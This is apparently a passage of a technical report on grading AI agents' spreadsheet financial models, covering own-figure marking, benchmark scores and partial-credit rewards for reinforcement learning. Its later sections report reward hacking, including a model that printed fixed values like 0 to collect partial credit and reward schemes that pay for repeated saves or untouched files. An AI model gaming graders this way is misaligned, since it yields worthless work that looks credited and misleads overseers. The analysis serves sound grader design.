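Examiners face the same problem when a candidate makes an error early in a long calculation. They usually use own-figure marking, which judges each step by whether it follows correctly from the candidate's own earlier figures. Under the English examination board AQA's *A-level Accounting Paper 1 Financial Accounting Mark scheme* (2023), a student loses marks for an error where it occurs but not for its consequences. The letters OF next to a mark show that this rule applies. OxfordAQA's *International GCSE Accounting additional specimen paper 2 mark scheme* (2025) uses almost the same wording.

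In one AQA question, students calculate a trader's gross profit. Sales are £225,000, returns from customers are £16,440 and the cost of sales is £157,720, so gross profit is £50,840. A student who forgets the returns gets £67,280 and loses the mark for revenue, but keeps the mark for gross profit because the subtraction is right for the student's own figures. The student would score 6 out of 7, or zero if only the final figure counted.

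Professional examinations use the rule too. According to ICAEW's *Marking guide for Role Simulation Examination March 2026* (2026), markers gave no partial marks but applied the own-figure rule to calculations. In one task, candidates calculate the full cost of a batch (£33,260), then add 25% to get a price of £41,575. A candidate who calculated a cost of £30,000 would earn the mark for a price of £37,500.

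In Scotland, SQA's *2024 Accounting Advanced Higher Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2024) tell markers always to follow an error through. In one question, much like the small investment, candidates forecast the cash flows from an old machine and a new one and calculate the NPV of each. The old machine brings in 182,000, 56,000 and 56,000 over three years, worth 250,390 today. A candidate who forgot the yearly maintenance of 18,000 would get 294,382, and should still receive the marks for discounting. SQA also prints two layouts for the cash flows, one starting from profit per unit and the other from total revenue and costs, and gives full marks for either.

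The rule has exceptions. AQA withholds the own-figure mark for a subtotal if the student includes an "alien" item, one that does not belong there. Cambridge International's *2027 specimen mark scheme paper 2* distinguishes OF marks from CF marks, which require the figure itself to be correct.

The AQA scheme also covers right numbers that don't follow from the student's working. In one question, a company issues free shares worth £560,000, and the student has to add that amount to share capital and deduct it from the share premium account. If the student has miscalculated the amount, the deduction earns its mark only if it repeats the same wrong figure. A student who added £500,000 and deducted £560,000 would get nothing for the deduction, although £560,000 is the figure in the model answer. B's NPV has the same fault, since it is close to the right number but does not follow from B's cash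 flows.

### The rule as an algorithm

A program can apply own-figure marking to a workbook in four steps:

1. Use the formulas in the reference workbook to find out which cells each graded cell depends on, and order the cells so that each comes after the ones it uses.
2. Compare the graded inputs with the values stated in the task.
3. For every other cell, put the candidate's own earlier values into the reference formula. Where the formula needs an input that is not among the graded cells, such as the discount rate, take it from the task.
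4. Compare the result with the candidate's value and label the cell.

| Candidate's value agrees with its own earlier figures | Candidate's value agrees with the reference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | correct |
| yes | no | inherited |
| no | yes or no | newly wrong |

Graded inputs aren't calculated from earlier figures, so they are either correct or newly wrong. Cells labelled correct or inherited pass. The last row of the table matters for workbooks like B because, if the program accepted any value that matched the reference, it would accept B's NPV without comparing it with B's cash flows.

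In the small investment, the order starts with growth, revenue, costs and EBITDA. Depreciation can come anywhere before EBIT, which leads to tax, free cash flow and NPV. The order also runs across the columns, because second-year revenue depends on first-year revenue. For workbook A, the second-year cells and NPV look like this:

| Cell | Reference | Workbook A | Expected from A's own figures | Label |
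|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 10% | 5% | 10% (stated in the task) | newly wrong |
| Revenue, year 2 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 × 1.05 = 1,050 | inherited |
| Costs, year 2 | 660 | 630 | 60% of 1,050 = 630 | inherited |
| EBITDA, year 2 | 440 | 420 | 1,050 − 630 = 420 | inherited |
| Depreciation, year 2 | 200 | 200 | 600 ÷ 3 = 200 | correct |
| EBIT, year 2 | 240 | 220 | 420 − 200 = 220 | inherited |
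| Tax, year 2 | 60 | 55 | 25% of 220 = 55 | inherited |
| Free cash flow, year 2 | 380 | 365 | 420 − 55 = 365 | inherited |
| NPV | 342.52 | 305.90 | 305.90, from 350, 365 and 380.75 | inherited |

In the whole workbook, 9 cells are correct, 13 are wrong only because of an earlier error, and 1 contains a new error. Crediting the 13 cells raises A's score from 9 to 22 out of 23, and the reviewer has to look only at the growth rate.

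In workbook B, everything up to EBIT is correct, and the rest comes out as follows:

| Cell | Reference | Workbook B | Expected from B's own figures | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, years 1 to 3 | 50, 60, 71 | 38, 45.60, 53.96 | 50, 60, 71 | newly wrong |
| Free cash flow, years 1 to 3 | 350, 380, 413 | 362, 394.40, 430.04 | 362, 394.40, 430.04 | inherited |
| NPV | 342.52 | 343.76 | 378.14 | newly wrong |

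B gets 19 of 23, compared with 17 when the grader only matches values. The three free cash flow cells now pass, because B subtracts its own tax correctly. NPV now fails, because B's cash flows imply 378.14 and the cell shows 343.76. The difference comes from the misplaced outlay, which neither the headline comparison nor the plain line-item checks could detect.

The three tax failures come from a single wrong rate, but they count separately because the tax rate is not one of the 23 cells. If the grader checked it as a 24th cell, the rate would count as a new error and the three tax cells as inherited errors. B would then have two new errors, matching the number of mistakes its author made. Own-figure marking therefore works better when the graded cells include the inputs, which plain matching does not need.

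The shorter list of ten required values (revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow in each year, plus NPV) includes no inputs, so the program combines the formulas for the missing rows. It calculates expected EBITDA as 40% of revenue, and expected free cash flow as 75% of EBITDA plus 50.

| Workbook | Values that match the reference | Values that pass own-figure marking |
|---|---|---|
| A (growth rate of 5%) | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
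| B (two errors that nearly cancel) | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C (another tax layout) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| D (inflation-adjusted) | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A now has two new errors instead of one, because the wrong growth rate shows up separately in second-year and third-year revenue. B loses a point for its NPV. C still gets full marks, since the merged formula doesn't need a tax row.

D's score improves, but the program still labels four values newly wrong, even though the workbook contains no mistakes. These are the three revenue figures and NPV. D calculates them with real growth and discount rates, while the program uses the nominal rates from the task. Own-figure marking separates a mistake from its consequences, but it can still mark a valid alternative method as wrong.

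### What the program needs to know about the workbook

The program can apply a reference formula only if it has found the right row for every value in that formula. Misidentifying a row therefore causes more errors in own-figure marking than in plain matching. Suppose the program mistakes the cost row for the EBITDA row in a perfect copy of the reference. Plain matching fails three cells, but own-figure marking fails nine because the program also uses the costs to calculate the expected EBIT and free cash flow.

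The grading program also needs a rule for missing rows. AQA lets a student keep the mark for a subtotal after leaving an item out, which amounts to treating the missing item as zero. That rule would misgrade workbook C because, with no tax row to read, the program would calculate first-year free cash flow as 400 and reject the correct 350. Merging formulas avoids this, but then a candidate who really did forget tax fails on free cash flow.

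Long, nested formulas also make a model's errors hard to pinpoint, as Poeltl and colleagues point out. Own-figure marking can place a mistake only between two values shown in the workbook. If a modeller calculates NPV directly from revenue in one cell, the program can mark the cell wrong but can't identify which part of the formula caused the error.

The tolerance should be tighter than for a comparison with the reference, because small deviations can build up from line to line. With 2% allowed at each step, first-year revenue of 1,020 passes. Costs should then be 612, so 600 passes, and EBITDA should be 420, so 428 passes. That EBITDA is 7% above the correct 400, yet the program has found no new errors. Since a spreadsheet calculates each line from the stored values of earlier ones, correct work should match the recalculated value almost exactly. A tolerance of about 0.2% would still accept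 the NPV of 342.19 from rounded discount factors.

### Circular calculations

Cells cannot be sorted by dependence when they depend on each other, as a loan repayment and interest on the loan's average balance can. Suppose the company borrows 300 at 6% and has 115 in the first year to cover both interest and repayment. The figures that fit are interest of 15 and a repayment of 100.

The program can still check such a loop, because the candidate's workbook already contains a value for every cell in it. Say an agent starts with interest of 18 on the opening balance, subtracts it from 115 to get a repayment of 97, and stops. The closing balance is 203, so the average balance is 251.50 and interest should be 15.09. The interest cell is a new error, while the error in the repayment of 97 is inherited. The same check would catch an agent that guesses an equity value to get a discount rate and never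 recalculates.

When several cells in a loop are newly wrong, the program can't identify the earliest mistake because none of them comes first. The labels can also mislead about what the agent was doing, since interest of 18 and a repayment of 97 are exactly what a modeller would get by deliberately charging interest on the opening balance.

### Easier work and wrong models with high marks

An early mistake can make everything after it easier to get right. Suppose a workbook wrongly sets the growth rate to 0% and has a revenue row that repeats 1,000 each year without using the growth rate. Own-figure marking gives it 22 of 23. The missing link between growth and revenue is a second mistake, but it changes no numbers when growth is zero.

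Poeltl and colleagues describe a larger case, in which one agent, Kimi K3, built a monthly approximation over 120 months instead of DayMonthYear, their ten-year daily model. The main difficulty of the task is keeping days, months and years consistent, so giving full marks to every later line that followed from the monthly figures would be far too generous.

Examiners rely on judgement in such cases. The International Baccalaureate's *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* tells markers to give fewer follow-through marks (its name for own-figure marks) if an error makes the question much simpler. The University of Glasgow tells markers to follow through after a minor slip in arithmetic or copying, but not after a major error. Neither instruction is easy to turn into a rule for a program. Using a growth rate of 5% instead of 10% looks like a minor slip, and mixing real and nominal money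 looks like a major error, but someone has to classify each kind of mistake.

The size of the mistake doesn't affect the score either. If A's author had typed 100% instead of 5%, revenue would double every year and the NPV would be 1,194.51, about three and a half times the correct figure. The workbook would still get 22 of 23, the same as A. A high mark therefore means that most of the calculations are sound, but not that anyone should act on the answer. AQA's rule even gives credit for a sensible interpretation of wrong figures, which in a company would lead to a wrong decision, however well argued.

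Some examination rules limit this. The International Baccalaureate scheme gives no mark for an impossible final answer, such as a sine of 1.5. When a mathematics question asks candidates to show that a calculation leads to a stated result, SQA normally withholds the last mark after an earlier error. A grader can likewise reject a market share above 100% and require some values to be correct outright, as Cambridge International does with its CF marks. For the small investment, NPV is the obvious candidate. It would have to match the reference and follow from the workbook's own cash flows, and neither A nor B meets both conditions.

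### Confirming a diagnosis by repairing the workbook

Own-figure marking compares numbers, so it doesn't show whether formulas produced them. If every figure in A were typed in, A would still get 22 of 23. A grader can check the formulas and the diagnosis by correcting the suspected mistake in a copy of the workbook and recalculating. This is an input-change test in which the new value is the one the task asked for.

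With the growth rate set to 10%, A matches the reference in all 23 cells, which confirms that growth was its only mistake. The typed-in version still shows 305.90. The workbook with zero growth and a repeated revenue row stays at 270.40, so correcting the growth rate reveals the missing link that own-figure marking missed. In B, correcting the tax rate makes tax and free cash flow match the reference but changes the NPV to 311.39, so B must contain another mistake.

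Repair also works on circular models, since the spreadsheet program solves the loop. Inputs are simple to repair, but formulas are much harder because the grader has to rewrite the reference formula to fit the candidate's layout. A practical compromise is to use own-figure marking to find the new errors, repair those in inputs, and send the rest to a reviewer.

### Evidence from three benchmarks

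None of the three main benchmarks reports own-figure scores, which give credit for correct calculations based on an earlier wrong figure, so they offer only indirect evidence of how many failures are inherited. On the Excel Modeling Benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 passes 89% of formula checks but only 64% of numerical ones when it builds workbooks from scratch. The gap is between 22 and 29 points for each of the top 20 agents. Vals AI attributes this gap to carried-forward errors.

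That is probably a large part of the explanation, but these formula checks test only whether a cell uses the right inputs. If B's author keeps the tax rate in an input cell, B would pass all of them, because its tax formula multiplies EBIT by the tax rate and its NPV formula refers to the discount rate, the outlay and the cash flows. The misplaced outlay is a new error in how the formula uses its inputs, and it would add to the gap just as an inherited error does. The two types of check may also cover different cells.

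The scores by type of financial model fit the same explanation but don't prove it. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 70 on both buyout and discounted cash flow models, compared with 87 on data summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 28 on buyouts and 85 on summaries. But Claude Fable 5.1 scores 81 on merger models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 84 on them, one point below its score on summaries. Merger models also link many calculations, so the length of the chain can't be the only factor. Vals AI could test its explanation by rescoring the same workbooks with own-figure marking. If carried-forward errors cause the gap between buyouts and summaries, most of that gap should disappear.

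BigFinanceBench comes closer to separating a mistake from its consequences. Wang and colleagues sorted the rubric criteria into three stages: retrieving data, choosing definitions and calculating. Calculation accounts for 63.2% of the points, retrieval for 29.5% and definitions for 5.8%. Taken at face value, the results suggest agents are weakest at calculation.

The rubrics cause some of that weakness, because each criterion requires a fixed value and gives no credit for a value calculated correctly from an earlier wrong one. In the Udemy question, an agent that used a retention rate of 96% instead of 97% would get growth of 0.74% instead of 1.74%. Even with perfect arithmetic, it would earn only 6 of the 30 printed points. It would lose 3 points for the rate and 21 for values that follow from it, and all 21 count as calculation. With own-figure marking, which would credit those later values,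 it would earn 27.

Attempts with all the right data and definitions avoid this problem. In these attempts, most systems earned 84% to 88% of the calculation points. Their calculation scores varied by about 50 percentage points between easy and hard questions (from the 10th to the 90th percentile), but only by about 5 between systems.

Wang and colleagues rightly call this analysis descriptive rather than causal. Attempts that get all the data and definitions right probably come more often from easier questions, so 84% to 88% may overstate how well the agents would calculate on the rest. A direct test would be to give an agent the correct data and definitions for every question and then score its calculations.

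Poeltl and colleagues reviewed every MBABench-2.0 attempt with a wrong final answer and assigned causes. The last column below is an inference about what own-figure marking would show.

| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example | Likely own-figure result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | simple interest instead of Canadian compounding | new errors in interest, later lines inherited |
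| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | unused credit line | new errors in borrowing, later lines inherited |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | answer cells left blank, or formulas that show `#NAME?` | no values to check |
| Implementation errors | 11% | 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 | new error in the last payment |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | share of customers grows past 100% | few new errors, implausible values inherited |

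The mix of causes differs between stronger and weaker agents. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreadings and poor judgement account for 85% of wrong attempts, and faults in building or delivering the model for 13%. Among the other eight agents, the shares are 52% and 47%. Strong agents therefore seem to fail typically by calculating the wrong thing competently. Own-figure marking would be generous to many of those workbooks, since one misread instruction can produce a few new errors and hundreds of inherited ones.

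These shares are also descriptive, since they come from the researchers' reading of finished attempts. They add up to 100%, so each attempt apparently counts under one cause even when it has several faults. On DayMonthYear, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol in Excel built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, which made its cash wrong by about 47 million, and also made a mistake in the circular calculation of the discount rate.

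Own-figure marking would count those as two new errors in two places, but it wouldn't explain either. B's tax rate of 19% could be a typing slip, a misreading of the task or another country's rate, and the tax row would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the agent's notes or a record of its work as well as the workbook.

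## Combining the checks into a score or a training reward

The checks on a workbook produce a list of passes and failures, but a leaderboard or a training procedure needs a single number. The designer must decide how much weight to give each check and whether a workbook that passes only some of them gets partial credit.

### Weighting the checks

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. The checks have weights that add up to 100%, and the score is the total weight of the checks that pass. With equal weights on the original 23 cells of the small investment, NPV counts for 4.3% of the score. A workbook with every line item right but the wrong NPV therefore scores 95.7%, although NPV is the only figure the user asked for.

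Weighting every cell equally also lets a row dominate the score just because it covers more periods. If the task also asked for the month-end balances of a ten-year loan, that row would add 120 cells and make up 84% of the score, while NPV's share would fall to 0.7%.

Grouping the cells by line item keeps rows with more periods from counting for more. Each line item gets a fixed share of the score, split equally among its periods. For the ten required values, a designer might give 20% each to revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow, and 40% to NPV. Each of the three years of revenue is then worth 6.7%. If the model ran monthly for ten years, each month's revenue would be worth 0.17%, but the whole row would still be worth 20%.

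Poeltl and colleagues similarly group their rubric's 129 criteria into 12 categories, each with a fixed share of the score however many criteria it contains. Formatting has 36 criteria and gets 9.5%, while accuracy has three and gets 19%. If every criterion counted equally, formatting would get 28% and accuracy 2%.

Within a category, each criterion has a weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1 depending on its importance, so one criterion at the top level outweighs five at the third. The accuracy category has one top-level criterion, which requires every final answer to be right, and two at the second level. The top-level criterion therefore gets 12/22 of the category's 19%, or 10.4% of the whole score. That is the largest weight of any criterion, but a workbook with wrong final answers could still score almost 90%.

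Giving the headline result more weight doesn't always make the score more reliable. Workbook B, whose two errors nearly cancel, matches seven of the ten required values and scores 70% with equal weights. With 40% of the weight on NPV, it scores 80%, because the extra weight falls on the one value that is correct only by accident.

### Credit for an untouched workbook

A weighted sum can also give points for no work. In MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, according to Poeltl and colleagues. Much of their rubric concerns structure and formatting, and the input file already has some of both. Other criteria are easy to meet by doing nothing, such as having no formula errors, which is true of any workbook without formulas.

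They partly correct for this by multiplying the weights of nine criteria by 0.35, because the input file already largely meets them. One of the nine requires the assumptions to be in one place. The reduction lowers its weight from 2.31% of the score to 1.03%, but the difference goes to other criteria in the same category. Their main measure, the pass rate, avoids the problem because an unchanged workbook has no answers and can't pass.

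The free points also make agents look closer together than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at maximum reasoning effort and 86.9 at low effort. If an untouched workbook scored exactly 50, the agent earned 80% of the remaining points at maximum effort and 74% at low effort, twice the original gap.

In the small investment, a template that already contained the stated inputs would pass two of the 23 checks (9%), the growth rate and first-year revenue, before an agent did any work. A designer can easily find such checks by grading the starting file. Turning them into deductions is better than deleting them, because an agent then gains nothing for leaving the growth rate alone but loses points for overwriting it.

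The problem is worse for tasks that change an existing workbook. *Financial Task Environment*, a small training environment on Hugging Face, gives 30% of the final grade for matching sheet names and 70% for matching cells, so an untouched file may already earn the 30%. One of its ten tasks is to find and correct formula errors, and two versions of MiniMax both scored 0.958 on it. If the comparison covers the whole workbook and only a few cells were wrong at the start, that score could mean the model fixed nearly every error or hardly any.

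### All-or-nothing and capped scores

The accuracy criterion in MBABench-2.0 is all-or-nothing, like the all-pass score in Finance Agent v2. One wrong, missing or typed-in answer is enough to fail it.

An all-or-nothing rule becomes stricter as the number of checks grows. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 82% of workbooks with ten answers would pass, but only 7% of those with 130. Real errors carry forward and so tend to occur together, so the true pass rate for a long model is higher than 7%. Even so, all-or-nothing scores are hard to compare across tasks of very different lengths.

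Mistakes by the grader add up in the same way. The judge model in MBABench-2.0 grades up to 109 criteria per workbook and wrongly fails about 1.8% of those the workbook meets. If those mistakes are independent, a perfect workbook would pass all 109 only about 14% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow between one and three failures at each level of importance, which raises that chance to 94.6%. They allow no failures on the final answers, which a program checks.

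A third option is a capped rule. It gives full marks only for a correct headline that also survives input-change tests, and anything else gets at most half:

- If NPV is right and the workbook passes every input-change test, the score is 1.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.5 × the share of line-item values that are right.

The table shows the three rules applied to the small investment. The weighted sum uses the 20/20/20/40 weights, and the line-item values are revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow in each year. The input-change tests set the tax rate to 30% and the discount rate to 15%, and every workbook that uses formulas has labelled cells for both.

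| Workbook | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (growth rate of 5%) | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| B (two errors that nearly cancel) | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| C (another tax layout) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D (inflation-adjusted) | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| E (every number typed in) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Correct except for the misplaced outlay | 60% | 0% | 50% |

Of the three rules, only the capped rule gives D full marks, because it uses line items only when the headline fails. That is right if the user needs only the NPV. If the task also includes nominal rows, the designer should require them for full marks.

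Half marks may be too generous for E, which has no formulas. A designer can lower the cap, or give line-item credit only for values that respond to a changed input. The capped rule also needs more preparation than the other two, because the grader has to find the input cells and recalculate the workbook several times.

### Why partial credit can help training

In training, the number matters because of how the procedure uses it. Chi and colleagues trained their spreadsheet agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the system attempts the same task several times and the procedure compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write as

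advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the system learns nothing from that task.

This happens often when the task is hard and the reward depends only on the headline. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. With 16 attempts it still fails all of them 72% of the time, and it needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success. When one of eight attempts does succeed, the signal is strong, because the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38.

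Partial credit lets the procedure compare attempts in the other groups. Suppose four attempts all get the NPV wrong but score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their line items. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The system still learns to work more like the fourth attempt.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If the four attempts had earned 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the advantages would be the same. A difference of one percentage point, perhaps from a formatting check or a judge's mistake, can therefore affect training as much as a 20-point difference in the line items.

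Because of the same property, a cap on partial scores has no effect in groups without a success. Halving all the partial scores in such a group leaves every advantage unchanged. In groups with a success, the cap widens the gap between the success and the near misses.

A check that every attempt passes has no effect on training, because it adds the same amount to each reward. First-year revenue is stated in the task, so most attempts will get it right. Checking it may raise a benchmark score but will rarely help train the agent.

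### When partial credit favours the wrong method

Partial credit can also make a method that never works more profitable than one that often does. Suppose an agent can build the small investment in two ways. The first always gives correct line items but puts the outlay inside Excel's NPV function. If NPV carries 20% of the weight, this method earns 0.8 every time and never gets the right answer. The second method gets everything right in 60% of attempts and earns 0.3 in the others, because it makes an early mistake. Its average reward is

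0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Training would therefore favour the first method. With a headline-only reward, the averages would be 0 and 0.6, and training would favour the second.

Halving the partial credit also reverses the order. The first method then scores 0.4, and the second scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.66. The second method now scores higher if it succeeds in more than about 29% of attempts, down from about 71% before the halving.

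The cap doesn't help when success is very rare. At a success rate of 2%, the second method would earn only 0.17 on average, well below 0.4. Training on hard tasks, where designers most want partial credit, could therefore still settle on the misplaced outlay. One response is to use partial credit only at the start of training and then switch to a headline-only reward.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a system towards a goal, can teach the system the wrong behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an experiment in which a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

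The step rewards in *Financial Task Environment* have the same weakness. An agent earns up to about 0.10 for each step in which it edits and saves the workbook, and it can take 15 steps. If a training procedure added up these rewards, an agent that saved the file 14 times and then submitted a worthless answer would earn about 1.40, compared with about 1.10 for an agent that submitted a perfect workbook after one edit.

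Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is safe. The designer defines a potential Φ, a number that measures how promising each state of the work is. The extra reward for a step is then

γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

where γ is the discount that the training procedure applies to later rewards. An agent that makes progress gains potential, and one that undoes the progress has to pay it back, so going in circles earns nothing. Adding this reward does not change which behaviour earns the most on average.

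In the small investment, the potential could be 0.2 for each finished row of correct values. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are as follows.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build revenue | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Build EBITDA | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Build free cash flow | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Submit the workbook | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The extra rewards add up to zero, so the agent gets only the headline reward, which is 1 if NPV is right and 0 if it is wrong.

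Ordinary partial credit leaves out the last row of the table, so an agent that submits three correct rows and a wrong NPV keeps its 0.6, while one that submits a blank sheet gets nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover credit that the agent keeps, because it requires the potential to return to the same value at the end of every attempt. A method that produced a perfect workbook every time would still earn the most under either scheme. But when every available method sometimes fails, partial credit can change which one earns the most, as in the comparison of 0.8 with 0.72.

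Safe shaping helps little with GRPO in its usual form, where each attempt gets one total reward. The extra rewards cancel within each attempt, so eight failed attempts still all get zero. Shaping can help only if the training procedure credits individual steps, which for a workbook means grading it after each step instead of once at the end.

### Results from training on spreadsheets

Experiments that compare partial with all-or-nothing rewards are more informative than these invented numbers, but none of the experiments described here trained a system to build financial models. The closest ones used spreadsheet tasks, and the others used programming problems.

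Chi and colleagues rewarded an attempt only if every graded cell matched the reference. In each of 60 training steps, their small model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks. The average reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.33, and the number of rounds of work per task fell from about 20 to 11.

On SpreadsheetBench, better instructions and tools raised the success rate from 12.0% to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning then added only 4.1 points. On a second set of 1,660 tasks from finance and other business fields, the success rate rose from 8.4% to 17.2%. It rose from 15.6% to 29.3% on the easiest finance tasks and from 8.1% to 19.3% on the most advanced, but stayed at 1.1% on property tasks.

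These results show that an all-or-nothing reward can work for spreadsheets when the agent already succeeds fairly often. If every training task had a success rate of 21%, only about 2% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. The real share must be higher, because some tasks are much harder than others. Chi and colleagues did not train a second model with partial credit, so their results don't show which reward is better.

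In *Fortune*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared different amounts of partial credit. They trained language models to answer questions about tables by writing a spreadsheet formula. A formula that gave the right answer earned 1, one that ran but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2, and one that didn't run earned 0. A readable response earned an extra 0.1 if the formula ran, and a response that a program couldn't parse received a penalty of 2.

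To test the value of 0.2, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, five times on the same data. The table shows its accuracy on HiTab, a set of questions about tables from statistical reports.

| Credit for a formula that runs but is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.98% |
| 0.1 | 70.64% |
| 0.2 | 72.32% |
| 0.3 | 72.04% |
| 0.4 | 70.53% |

Giving some partial credit raised the result by at least 12 points compared with giving none. The results for values from 0.1 to 0.4 are too close to identify a best one. The main results in the same paper include 71.19% for what appears to be the same setup with 0.2, so two runs can apparently differ by about a point.

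Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's weakness at writing formulas. It has to learn to write formulas that run before it can learn to write correct ones. Their partial credit rewards any formula that runs, even `=1`, but gives nothing for a correct intermediate value, so their result is not evidence for line-item credit. The equivalent for the small investment would be a small reward for a workbook that opens and recalculates without errors.

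### When credit for running code goes wrong

The same credit of 0.2 failed in *Agnostics* (2025), a project that trains models to program in many languages. The project trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on competition problems in Lua and gave it 0.2 for a program that ran but produced a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full reward during training. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as 0. After training, it scored lower than one of the project's main models on two sets of Lua problems.

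A calculation suggests why the two projects had such different results. A program that prints 0 scores 0.2 every time. A genuine attempt scores 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong, and 0 if it crashes. Printing 0 scores higher on average whenever genuine attempts crash more than four times as often as they succeed. For example, with a success rate of 5% and a crash rate of 30%, a genuine attempt averages 0.18.

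In Fortune, the untrained model already answered 33% of the HiTab questions correctly. A meaningless formula would have earned a higher average reward only if the model's crash rate exceeded 130%, which is impossible, and the bonus for readable responses doesn't change this. The Lua problems were probably much harder for the model at the start. A designer can measure the model's accuracy and crash rate on a few hundred attempts before training and set the partial credit accordingly.

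Giving more credit for code that runs makes the shortcut more attractive. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the last 0.4 depends on passing tests. A spreadsheet grader designed the same way would give 0.6 to any workbook that opened, recalculated and showed some number next to the label "NPV".

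### Evidence from tests of program code

Programming is a closer parallel to line items, because a grader usually runs many tests on each program. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests that pass, which corresponds to weighting every cell in a workbook equally.

Li and colleagues compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one, holding everything else constant. They trained three small models for 768 steps each, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on 403 new problems. They repeated the comparison for one model with a second algorithm, RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the success rate for a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

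| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

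The pass-rate reward made no reliable difference to single attempts, and it was about two points worse over 16 attempts in all four comparisons. It sped up learning at first with the DeepSeek model and GRPO, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using all-or-nothing throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

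Partial credit did give the procedure more to compare, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether those rewards pushed the model in the right direction. They took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and used a stronger model to find a correct solution to each. One training update barely changed how likely the model being trained was to produce that solution.

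This seems to be because a high pass rate is a poor sign that a program is nearly correct. A language model sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with the wrong approach. 318 of the problems had both kinds, and in 116 of these the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. For example, one brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, so it ranked above a program with a better method and a small mistake.

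Workbooks A and B show the same problem. A needs only one number changed to become correct, while B needs two separate repairs. But A matches three of the ten required values and B matches seven, so training would favour B if both were in the same group. Own-figure marking reverses the order, giving A eight and B six. Program tests rarely depend on each other in a known order, so Li and colleagues had no equivalent correction to try. Their results may therefore be too pessimistic about line-item credit that allows for carried-forward errors.

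Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found a second fault in the pass rate, similar to the problem with the 120-month row. Most tests of a program are easy, and together they outweigh the few hard ones. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests were ones their model already passed over 80% of the time. An attempt can therefore beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones. In their trials on competition problems, the plain pass rate did worse than an all-or-nothing reward.

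Their remedy divides the weight of each test by the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a large cluster of easy tests counts for about as much as a single test. It also gives extra weight to tests that the model rarely passes. The weights are recalculated from each group of attempts, so a test loses weight as the model passes it more often. The remedy then adds a separate reward for passing every test.

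This raised the success rate by up to 8.83 points over the other rewards they tried, but the gain may have come from the new weights, the separate reward for full success, or both. The weights Li and colleagues tried without success were fixed before training and had no such extra reward, which may explain the different results.

In a financial model, grouping by line item removes much of this imbalance, because the designer knows in advance which cells belong together. But grouping doesn't account for some line items being harder than others. In the small investment, revenue and EBITDA follow from simple multiplication and subtraction, while free cash flow also requires correct handling of depreciation and tax. If most attempts get the first two rows right, the weights of Wang, Liu and colleagues would shift credit towards free cash flow, where the attempts still differ.

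## Testing the grader before relying on it

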